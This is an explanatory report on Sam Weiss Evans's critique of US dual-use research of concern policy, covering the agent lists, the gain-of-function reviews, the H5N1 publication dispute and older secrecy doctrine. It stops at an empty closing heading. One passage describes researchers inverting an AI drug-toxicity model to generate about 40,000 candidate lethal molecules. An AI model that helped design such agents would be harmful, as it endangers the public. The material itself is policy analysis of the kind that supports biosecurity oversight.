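# Sam Weiss Evans's critique of US policy on dual-use research of concern

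## What is dual-use research of concern, and how did US policy define it?

Sam Weiss Evans is a biosecurity adviser and a scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science and society shape each other. Since 2016 Evans has argued that US policy on "dual-use research of concern" covers a short list of known dangers and leaves unexamined most of the ways biology might do harm. Evans traces this weakness to a mistaken picture of science, in which knowledge comes in separate pieces that a government can release or hold back.

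Evans studied lists of this kind before writing about US biosecurity policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Sam Weiss Evans*, the subject of Evans's Oxford doctorate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the way its members revise their dual-use lists. Evans later held research posts at Harvard, led work on biosecurity at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and then joined the Federation as a senior adviser. The critique first appeared in *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, a 2016 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Evans developed it in a paper for a National Academies committee, *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* (2017). (Nicholas G. Evans, a philosopher who writes on the same subject, is a different person.)

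Dual-use research is research done for legitimate purposes whose results someone could also use to do harm. A study of how a virus escapes immunity may guide the design of a better vaccine, but it may also interest someone who wants to defeat the existing one. The term is problematic because it is so broad. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, wrote that one could argue that virtually all life-science research has dual-use potential. Evans observes that this remark can support two quite different policies. Officials may look for a narrower category that is worth policing, or they may build attention to security into every stage of research. Evans thinks the United States has put far more effort into the narrower category and has neglected the alternative.

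That narrower category is dual-use research of concern, or DURC. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) defined it as life-science research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to produce findings or tools that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences." The threat may be to public health, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. "Directly" seems to exclude findings that would become dangerous only after much more work, and the reference to current understanding limits the category to what reviewers can foresee at the time. The definition doesn't name any microbes; the lists are in a separate part of the policy that set its scope.

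### From the anthrax attacks to a list of 15 agents

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and US senators. Congress tightened control over dangerous microbes in the USA PATRIOT Act of that year and in a bioterrorism act of 2002. Under the regulations that followed, only registered laboratories and screened individuals may hold, use or transfer select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said in Senate testimony, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (2024), that the list had nearly 70 entries. Breaking the rules can bring fines and criminal penalties.

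These rules keep dangerous material away from people who might misuse it, but they do not deal with what a person could learn from a published experiment. A National Academies committee addressed that gap in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee identified seven classes of experiment that scientists should submit for review before starting work. A local biosafety committee would review each proposal, and an expanded national committee at NIH would take the hard cases.

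The Fink committee offered its seven classes as illustrations. It confined them to microbes to avoid improbable scenarios and expected that the government would need to widen them over time. It did not tie them to particular pathogens. One class included making a harmless microbe virulent, and a list of dangerous microbes would by definition leave out a harmless one.

The committee also proposed the advisory board that became the NSABB. In 2007 the board published a framework for oversight, and Evans credits the board with coining the term DURC. According to Wolinetz, experts argued for years over what the term should cover without finding a workable definition, because each candidate either included too many low-risk studies or missed some that posed real risks. The federal agencies settled on a compromise, a grid of 15 agents and seven types of experiment.

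The government issued the resulting policy on March 29, 2012, during a dispute over whether journals should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Its 15 agents and toxins include the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and botulinum neurotoxin. Two are livestock viruses, which cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. The list includes no plant pathogens, although the definition of DURC mentions crops. The seven experiment types are based on the Fink committee's, with some merged and others added.

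| Fink report, 2004 | Nearest type in the 2012 policy |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or immunization without clinical or agricultural justification |
| Conferring resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Conferring resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping the agent evade detection |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhancing the harmful consequences of a listed agent |
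| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Increasing stability, transmissibility or the ability to disseminate the agent |
| Altering the range of hosts | Altering the range of hosts or the tissues that the agent infects |
| Evading diagnosis or detection | Part of the type on resistance |
| Enabling weaponization | Partly the type on stability and dissemination |
| No separate class | Making a host population more susceptible |
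| No separate class (synthesis of smallpox virus came under weaponization) | Recreating an eradicated or extinct listed agent |

The two columns are worded similarly. The large change is that every type in the 2012 policy applied only to work with one of the 15 agents. The Fink committee had offered its types as examples for discussion, but eight years later the government was using them to set the limits of what it looked for.

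### The three tests

The 2012 policy gave duties to the federal agencies that fund or conduct research. A companion, the U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014), gave duties to universities and other research institutions. The government released it on September 24, 2014, and it took effect a year later. Under the two policies a project at a US institution came up for DURC review only if it met all three of these tests:

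1. The US government funded or conducted the project or, under the 2014 policy, the institution received US government money for life-science research of any kind.
2. The project used at least one of the 15 listed agents and toxins.
3. The project produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of the seven listed effects.

Evans's account of this rule in the Issues in Science and Technology essay is slightly inaccurate. Evans writes that oversight covered only federally funded research on items on the Select Agent List. The rule covered fewer agents than that. All 15 were select agents, but most select agents were not among the 15, and the 2014 policy also left out certain officially recognized weakened strains. The 2014 rule did, however, reach some research without federal funding. A university with NIH grants had to review its work on Ebola virus even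 when a private foundation paid for that project. A company that took no federal money for life-science research could do the same experiment with no DURC review. The short agent list makes Evans's case stronger than the essay does, while the funding gap was real but smaller than the essay implies.

If a project met the three tests, the lead scientist reported it to a review committee of at least five people, which decided whether it also fitted the broad definition of DURC. If it did, the institution had 90 days to send the funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risk, and the research was not supposed to go ahead until the agency had approved a plan. Agencies could ask for tighter security or a different experimental design. In harder cases they could request voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the research or withdraw funding. An institution that ignored the policy could lose its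 federal funding. The government stressed that the DURC label did not mean scientists should abandon a project or keep quiet about it.

The definition therefore covered much more research than institutions were required to review. Officials acknowledged in the 2014 policy that research outside its scope might also be DURC, and they allowed institutions to review more than the policy required, without federal oversight of the extra reviews.

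The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 18 comments on whether to expand the policy's scope. Eleven favored the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favored expansion. One commenter suggested dropping the list of pathogens and reviewing any research in the seven experiment types, which comes close to what the Fink committee had recommended. The office kept the list, reasoning that this kind of review would be new to many institutions, and said it would consider an expansion once they had some experience.

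Wolinetz, who oversaw science policy at NIH for part of this period, later said that the compromise's short list invited "checkbox compliance," because anyone who did not work with the 15 agents could ignore the policy and its purpose. But Wolinetz also thinks the policy made the laboratories that handle high-risk pathogens stop to consider what their experiments might teach other people, which decades of debate had not done. A consultation in 2017 suggested that some institutions were voluntarily looking beyond the list.

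### The gain-of-function rules

The U.S. developed a separate line of policy for gain-of-function research. In the broad sense given in a U.S. government FAQ from November 2014, the term covers any modification that gives a biological agent new or enhanced activity. Virologists objected to the label because this definition includes a great deal of routine microbiology. The policy dispute concerns the much smaller set of experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

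The H5N1 papers had started the argument, but accidents in the summer of 2014 led to a funding decision. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes them. In June, dozens of employees at a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, and soon afterward news broke that the CDC had shipped out a dangerous flu virus by mistake.

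On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for work on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (U.S. government, 2014). The pause applied to projects that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the respiratory route, in mammals. Scientists could still test naturally occurring strains unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause.

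The pause overlapped only partly with the DURC list. It covered the SARS and MERS viruses, which were not among the list's 15 agents. It also covered every influenza virus, whereas the list named only highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 strain.

The government planned to have a new policy within a year, but it took more than three. On January 9, 2017, the White House science office published *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). It advised agencies to set up a special review for work that would create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Whether work needed review depended on what a pathogen might be able to do after enhancement, regardless of which pathogen it was. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a review on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. A panel of government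 experts from several fields had to examine each qualifying proposal before the department decided whether to fund it. Wolinetz calls the process rigorous but sees a major weakness in its timing, because grant applications are confidential until an agency funds them, so the public could see little of the panel's reasoning.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued on May 6, 2024, combined the two lines of oversight. Category 1 replaced DURC, and Category 2 replaced the 2017 review. Category 1 still combined a list of agents with a list of experimental outcomes, but it included many more agents. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* shows that pathogens could now qualify through their risk group, a standard ranking of microbes by the danger they pose. Category 2 covered pathogens with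 enhanced pandemic potential. Its definition, in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, includes research that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification."

RAND's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the 2024 policy still applied only to government-funded research, and that covering privately funded work would take new regulations or a new law. RAND also found that the 2024 policy dropped a safeguard from the earlier pandemic-pathogen policies, a principle against creating pathogens that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic unless someone made them.

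The 2024 policy had a one-year lead time. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research." The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the federal health-preparedness agency ASPR, explains that the order required agencies to revise or replace the policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on July 20, 2026, replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies.

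## What do lists of pathogens and experiments miss?

Evans makes four claims about what goes wrong when a government decides in advance which agents and experiments to review:

- Most research that someone could misuse falls outside the tests.
- Officials add a danger to the list only after scientists have described it in the open literature.
- Universities and journals lack staff who could recognize risky work for themselves.
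- Researchers whose work is off the list infer that it is safe.

Anyone can check the claim about scope against the text of the rules. The other three claims are about how officials and scientists behave, and there is less evidence for them.

In *Constructing New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* (2017), a set of slides for a National Academies committee, Evans argues that DURC governance misses most dual-use research, new security concerns, and all foreign and non-federally funded research. The last item overstates the funding gap, as the 2016 essay did. However, the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* that privately funded and foreign research may escape some US oversight.

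### Four projects under the 2014 tests

Suppose a US university with an NIH grant studies whether H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between mammals. Highly pathogenic bird flu is on the list, and increased transmissibility is one of the seven effects, so a committee has to decide whether the project is DURC. The two studies behind the H5N1 dispute were of this kind. NIH funded both, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a presentation by Patterson (2012), NIH's associate director for science policy. Both teams had finished their experiments before the government issued its first DURC policy.

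Suppose the same university builds a gene drive in a mosquito. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Evans points out that scientists could design one to alter or kill off an entire population. But a mosquito isn't one of the 15 agents, so the project never reaches the review committee.

A third team at the university synthesizes a virus that is not on the list. One of the seven effects is recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, but it applies only to agents on the list, so the policy doesn't cover this project either.

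Evans's 2022 essay, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, describes the fourth project. Researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had spent years building AI models to predict whether a potential drug would be toxic. After being invited to a security conference, they asked what would happen if they searched for toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules likely to be lethal. They included the chemical weapon VX and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more potent than known chemical weapons. The researchers wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us."

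This project fell outside the DURC policy because it involved no listed agent. Being done on a computer would not alone have excluded it, since NIH's FAQ, *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014), counted modeling and bioinformatics as life sciences.

| Project | Federal funding | Listed agent | Listed effect | DURC review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 transmissibility, NIH-funded university | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
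| Gene drive in a mosquito, same university | Yes | No | No | No |
| Synthesis of an unlisted virus, same university | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI toxicity model, drug company | Depends on the company's other grants | No | No | No |

The middle two projects still get some review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that institutions with NIH funding for this kind of work must have a biosafety committee, which reviews nearly all research with altered or laboratory-made genetic material. The committee checks whether the containment and safety practices are adequate. It doesn't have to ask what a malicious reader could do with the results, which is the question the DURC policies were supposed to add.

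The AI case is better evidence about researchers' training than about the list. The molecules were chemicals that existed only as computer predictions, so a policy on dangerous biology is not the obvious way to regulate them. Evans mentions that the researchers had previously worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but they still had not considered how someone might misuse their models.

In the 2016 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Evans writes that two projects helped prompt officials to develop the DURC concept. One was a 1997 project at Penn State on aerosols that could bypass the lungs' natural defenses. The other was the synthesis of poliovirus from scratch, which Evans dates to 2001. The finished policy would have covered neither, because the Penn State project used no select agents and poliovirus was not on the list.

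Officials could reply that they left these projects out on purpose. ClearanceJobs (2012), a trade publication, quoted the government's rationale that the 15 listed agents "pose the greatest risks of deliberate misuse" and have the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. On that view, poliovirus is not on the list because other agents pose greater risks.

This reply works less well for a 2001 experiment in which scientists made a mousepox strain that could defeat vaccines. Mousepox was never on the list, but according to GAO, the worry was that someone might apply the same techniques to smallpox, which is on it. The danger came from a method that could be used on other viruses, and a list of agents is poorly suited to identifying such methods.

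### Late updates, thin staffing and false reassurance

When a laboratory makes a new synthetic organism, officials can't list it until someone knows that it causes disease. By then, Evans argues, scientists may have described it so extensively in public that nobody can control the information. This is a strong argument against using lists to contain knowledge, but a weaker one against lists in general, because a late entry can still restrict who holds the organism and which experiments come next.

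US officials moved more slowly than this argument requires. They said in 2014 that they would consider the expansion, but it did not appear until 2024. Lists can change faster, though. In November 2021, less than two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the select agent list.

Evans argues that most universities and journals have nobody with both the information and the training to judge how someone might misuse a finding. NIH acknowledged part of this problem early on. One challenge listed in Patterson's slides is that traditional training in the life sciences does not cover misuse. According to the slides, identifying DURC also takes more judgment than applying the rules on animal or human subjects. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that advises the government, described large differences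 between institutions. Some have departments with expertise in pathogens and biosecurity, while at others one person may oversee all research.

But the shortage of staff is also an argument for keeping the scope small. MITRE warned that a lone reviewer would need longer to deal with a much larger list. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2023) saw advantages in giving institutions a wider duty, since it might make all investigators more thoughtful about security, but feared that institutions might shut down areas of research they lacked the capacity to review. The 2024 policy raised the number of listed agents and toxins from 15 to 91, according to the CITI Program, which provides research training. COGR, an association of universities, objected to "substantial new burdens." Evans's claims about scope and staffing are therefore in tension unless somebody pays for more reviewers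 or finds a cheaper way to review.

Evans's claim about false reassurance implies that a list can do harm outside its own scope. In a *Presentation to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2022), Evans said that a narrow definition encourages the idea that non-DURC research is "not a security concern at all." Evans calls this compliance instead of curiosity. A curious researcher asks what could go wrong whether or not a rule applies, instead of just checking whether one does.

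Wolinetz's remark about "checkbox compliance" supports Evans here, but it is an official's impression, not a measurement. Evans also drew on a project that approached more than 50 organizations, including funders, publishers and universities, about how they manage biological risks. Many were reluctant to share their practices and unsure whether those practices were any good, though these organizations were at least as sophisticated as the ones that took part. This is evidence of secrecy and low confidence, but it doesn't show that a list caused either. It also suggests that some institutions had more expertise than Evans's claim about staffing implies.

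A list does not have to make an institution complacent. In slides from 2012 that COGR published, Duke University reported that it had gone beyond the policy's scope to cover all research with recombinant DNA and high-risk work in high-containment laboratories. Duke concluded that existing biosafety committees could review dual-use potential even without a formal rule or an agreed definition. But it also found that investigators were "not fully ready" to identify such work themselves, so they still needed a committee to identify much of it. Duke expected synthetic biology to be hard to capture.

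Government officials have sometimes discouraged curiosity more directly. Evans told the NSABB about an exercise in which young scientists would have tested gene-synthesis companies for gaps in how they screen DNA orders. The organizers had developed it with the FBI, and the National Security Council stopped it three days before launch.

### The streetlight effect

In a 2026 briefing paper that gives Evans as its contact, the Federation of American Scientists extends the argument from the DURC list to US biosecurity as a whole. It borrows the idea of the streetlight effect, after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Agencies, on this account, recognize only the problems that their existing tools can address. The paper gives four examples:

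- NIH's biosafety guidelines bind only institutions with federal funding, which leaves out a growing share of research and much of biotechnology outside health.
- The select agent program controls a small list of deadly pathogens, so researchers who use none of them conclude that they needn't worry about security.
- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security works through export controls, and concerns that do not fit an export control are in effect invisible to it.
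- US implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention focuses on states and on the intention to make weapons, so civilian dual-use research is out of scope.

The criticism that these tools are narrow works only if some research escapes all of them and nobody has the job of watching for it. A tool can be narrow by design, as export controls are. The paper argues that no US government body has the detection and prevention of biological threats as its primary mandate. A plausible case of research that escapes the tools would be a gene drive made in insects by a company with no federal money. NIH's guidelines would not bind the company, the insect would not be a select agent, and a peaceful purpose would take the project outside the weapons convention. Other regulators would have a say before anyone released the insects, but probably not before the company published its method.

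### Do the lists miss most of the risk?

Evans still sees a use for lists. The 2022 presentation describes the narrow definition as clear, workable for existing biosafety committees, and focused on agents and experiments of known concern. The essay from the same year calls list-based control "very limited, though still essential," and the 2026 briefing paper accepts hazard lists where officials already know how serious a danger is.

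The more serious objection is that Evans measures how much research the policy covers, rather than how much of the danger. If the potential for catastrophe lies in a few agents, a policy can cover nearly all the danger while leaving out nearly all research.

In an illustration with invented numbers, scientists run 10,000 projects in a year, and 250 of them pass the tests and go to review. Reviewers miss the other 97.5%. If the unlisted projects average 1 unit of risk each, their total risk is 9,750 units. Listed projects that are 10 times as risky on average add 2,500 units, so review covers only about 20% of the total risk. Review would cover half the risk if listed projects were 39 times as risky, and 90% if they were 351 times as risky, although reviewers would see the same 250 projects in each case.

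A ratio of several hundred seems quite possible, since most biology has little potential for mass harm, while a pandemic virus could kill millions of people. But averages can hide outliers. In the last case, if one unlisted project were about 220 times as risky as a typical listed one, the share that review covers would fall from 90% to about half. Evans's argument is best read as being about such outliers. The 2022 essay argues that new concerns are most likely to arise where security attention is lowest. Evans supports this prediction with individual cases, not with an estimate of how often they occur.

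Several people defend a narrow scope because they think the risks are concentrated. OSTP's *Request for Information; Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight* (2023) assumes that only "a small subset" of life-science research could pose such risks. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) urged Congress to concentrate on a "narrow set" of risks that could affect society as a whole. Pannu wanted officials to regulate only the few biological AI models with dangerous capabilities, to avoid impeding low-risk research.

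The fullest defense comes from Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023), in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*. The signatories want strict review for experiments that could start or worsen an epidemic. They expect the vast majority of experiments to remain outside that review, including most work on influenza, HIV and tuberculosis. They call the 15-agent list outdated, but they also reject the longer lists the government was considering as a replacement because, they argue, the danger to the public depends on the organism an experiment produces, whatever the scientists started with. They would keep lists only as illustrations.

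One of the signatories, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, made a similar case in slides for the NSABB, *Enhanced PPPs, DURC, and a unified framework* (2023). He sorted research by the harm an accident could do and by whether someone could misuse the work. Anthrax is a weapons concern, but it does not spread from person to person, so an accident mainly endangers laboratory workers. Experiments with potential pandemic pathogens threaten the wider public through both accidents and misuse. Lipsitch therefore gave these experiments special attention, but he said that lists seem "guaranteed to be incomplete" and encourage gaming.

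So the concentration of risk supports a small scope but does little to support this particular list. If pandemics are the main worry, it is strange to include botulinum neurotoxin but leave out the SARS virus. Official rankings have a similar problem. Pannu notes that they put some pathogens that could cause a pandemic in lower risk tiers, because the rankings give too little weight to society-wide harm.

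The two camps also overlap. NIH (2022) compiled public comments on DURC oversight, and one submission carries the names of Inglesby, Cicero, Lipsitch, Pannu and Sam Weiss Evans. Evans disagrees with the others mainly about the research that remains after reviewers have dealt with the pandemic risks. A test based on expected outcomes would catch the mousepox experiment if the test covered all pathogens, but it would do little about a gene drive or a danger that nobody could reasonably have expected.

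### How many projects reached review?

The reviewed area of research was small. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents and toxins. These annual figures can't be added to get a total, because many projects last several years and are counted more than once.

The figures also do not show how many projects were DURC, since using a listed agent was only one of the tests. Agencies count the projects that met the full definition but report the number to the president's homeland security adviser, not to the public. Two other health agencies, ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration, told GAO that as of December 2024 they had funded no DURC.

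ASPR's *Research Reviews* page lists four projects in total for the separate review of enhanced pandemic pathogens. Two were studies of how bird flu spreads. NIH's peer reviewers approved them in 2013, but they then fell under the 2014 funding pause. After a review that began in 2018, the department accepted them on condition that the researchers made changes. The other two projects reached the department in 2019 and 2024, and it rejected the parts that involved enhanced pathogens. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project, which was also about influenza, but none of the 2024 project.

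Four projects in about seven years could mean that very little work of this kind exists, or that funding officials rarely refer it. The rules required a referral when a project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* records that GAO asked the department in 2023 to set a standard for that phrase. The department had not done so by December 2025.

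As an example of the uncertainty, Lipsitch told the NSABB about a set of experiments that the journal Science had just described. He thought they should go through the review, but the public had no way to find out whether they had. The figures help even less with Evans's main worry, because no agency counts the dual-use projects that fall outside the tests. In January 2026, GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews and the number of higher-risk pathogen projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

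## Why does Evans think these policies frame security too narrowly?

Evans thinks adding entries to the DURC list would not be enough to fix it. In the 2016 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Evans argues that lists follow from two assumptions that most people pick up in science classes. One is that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as the fact that a certain microbe causes a certain disease, and that a government can release or withhold each piece, so officials can list the dangerous ones. The other is that science works best when society and politics leave it alone, so officials should keep the list short.

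Evans accepts that controlling pieces of knowledge can work when officials know which pieces are dangerous, whom to keep them from, and how to stop those people from getting them. A nuclear weapons laboratory may meet these conditions. But most biologists work in open laboratories, and the threat may come from an individual rather than an enemy state.

### Atomic secrets, the Corson report and NSDD-189

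Evans starts the history with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power secret by default, wherever it came from. The Atomic Energy Commission could release anything it judged safe to publish. Anyone who passed on this "restricted data" with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Unlike the wartime secrecy around the Manhattan Project, the controls had no expected end.

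Here the government clearly treats knowledge as pieces that it can hold back. In the same section, though, Congress told the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms which is essential to scientific progress." Evans dates the belief in unfettered research to the 1950s and 1960s, but Congress had already written a version of it into the Act.

By the early 1980s, defense officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American research. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, studied the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It found that a lot of technology was leaking, but that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment," which meant staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy.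 It opposed any restriction on university research unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly and would soon move from basic science to application.
- It had direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other sources had equally secure controls.

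The panel thought the government should consider classifying work that would soon lead to military products. For a small gray area, it suggested that universities could keep nationals of certain countries off a project and give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a paper.

Evans is right that the National Academies panel drew lines around research, and the panel also thought a careful list of critical technologies could be useful. But it did not think all knowledge could be divided into separate pieces. It wrote that practical know-how is "rarely communicated effectively in written form" and that people acquire it through long, hands-on work. That helps explain why its gray-area rules covered who could join a project as well as what scientists could publish.

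Evans makes a similar observation about the Bucy report, a 1976 Pentagon study. The report recognized that people transfer technology largely by working together, yet it still accepted export controls, which work best on distinct items. This suggests a better version of Evans's claim: officials often know that knowledge is more than a set of separate pieces, but they keep choosing tools that can't control the rest of it.

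President Reagan supported the Corson panel's position in *National Security Decision Directive 189* (NSDD-189, 1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research," meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and agencies should classify information where national security requires control. Evans reads this as making classification the only acceptable tool. However, the directive also allows restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes." The select agent rules rest on statutes, so Congress can and does restrict research without classifying it.

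The DURC policies do not rest on a statute of their own, which helps explain why agencies could only ask for voluntary cuts to an unclassified paper. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, also think that NSDD-189 tightly limits what agencies can do about research that scientists intend to publish. (The first author is Nicholas G. Evans.)

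### The NSABB's eight principles

In 2007 the NSABB published eight principles for communicating research with dual-use potential. Evans uses them to show that the same assumptions shaped biosecurity policy.

| NSABB principle | Assumption that Evans finds in it |
|---|---|
| 1. Open sharing has fostered a steady stream of advances | Research leads in a straight line to public benefits |
| 2 and 3. Science depends on communication, so restrictions should be rare | Basic research is a protected space without social or political influences |
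| 4. Weigh the risks and benefits of communicating | Danger is a technical question for experts |
| 5. Consider a range of options, not just yes or no | None; it pushes against the assumptions |
| 6. Think about communication throughout a project | None; it pushes against the assumptions |
| 7 and 8. Avoid public misunderstanding and maintain trust | The public is uniform, fearful and ignorant |

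Evans argues that this way of thinking turns each dispute into a contest between freedom and security, which officials settle by marking off a small amount of work as dangerous. This criticism is a little harsh. The board wrote the principles for research that someone had already recognized as dual-use, so they understandably offer little help in recognizing it. Weighing risks and benefits can also include political and public views. Evans is more convincing in pointing out that even intelligence agencies find this kind of analysis difficult.

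Evans approves of Principles 5 and 6 because they present communication as a series of choices that starts when scientists design an experiment, but objects that no institution made those choices a routine part of research. The H5N1 dispute supports this objection, since the NSABB first reviewed the two studies after both teams had finished the work and submitted their papers.

### The H5N1 dispute

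Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a modified H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread among mammals.

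In the fall of 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended that Science and Nature publish the main findings but leave out details that would help someone make such a virus. The government passed on this advice in late December, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The journals were willing to follow it if officials found a way to share the details with scientists who needed them.

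On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Evans writes that "federal moratoriums" followed the dispute, first on H5N1 research and then on a wider range of gain-of-function research. The 2014 funding pause was federal, but scientists declared, extended and ended the H5N1 moratorium themselves. NIH and the CDC said they would abide by it. Fouchier and García-Sastre declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, about a year after it began.

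The error matters because Evans also writes that scientists "call foul at any attempt at intervention." Here they intervened in their own work, although Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried the government might stop it. Evans's claim that scientists accepted the moratoriums only because they expected them to be temporary is better supported. Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, said at the time that researchers were concerned about an open-ended pause.

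In February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. Its members read the revised papers, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

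Evans credits this outcome to the added context. In the Issues in Science and Technology account, the authors eased the board's worries by adding material about the wider field of research, their safety measures and the public health benefits. "The solution wasn't to communicate less," Evans writes, "but to communicate more!"

The record partly supports this. The board's majority said the revisions helped them better understand how the findings could help flu surveillance, and noted that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions. In CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Kawaoka said explaining the public health implications had played a key role.

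But the majority's first reason was technical. As they now read the data, the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The NSABB still thought that publishing the papers raised dual-use concerns. It wanted the authors to say more about some things and less about others, and warned them not to add information that would help someone make a virus with both properties. It also urged the government to create a secure way of sharing sensitive findings with selected scientists.

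The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted that the benefits would come quickly, partly because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

One of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that NIH had designed the meeting to produce the result, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News.) He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research themselves, so they had a stake in the decision. He also called the security briefing "one of the most incomplete" he had ever heard. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for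 NSABB*, NIH's Amy Patterson denied that the agenda favored any outcome and said Osterholm had not commented on the draft.

The available options may also have affected the vote. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had essentially ruled out a redacted version, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Some may have voted for publication because they didn't want to suppress the whole paper, rather than because context had settled their worries.

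Evans also cites Kathleen Vogel, who studied how intelligence agencies assessed the papers. Vogel argued that one analyst trained in science and ethnography (the close observation of people at work) could have learned a great deal that was not in the manuscripts from ten days of laboratory visits. Her claim is not based on actual visits, but it fits other accounts of the agencies. The World's *Publishing data on new disease strains draws concern of intelligence analysts* (2016) reports that the agencies joined the deliberations only after the board's first recommendations. A policy brief from the Belfer Center at Harvard adds that biological threat analysts had only ad hoc contact with science advisers and almost none with social scientists.

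Osterholm's low opinion of the briefing is consistent with Vogel's criticism. But Osterholm wanted the briefing to cover more threats, such as rogue scientists and eco-terrorists, and he voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. Learning more about an experiment's context will not always make people less worried about it.

### If all research is dual use, whose security counts?

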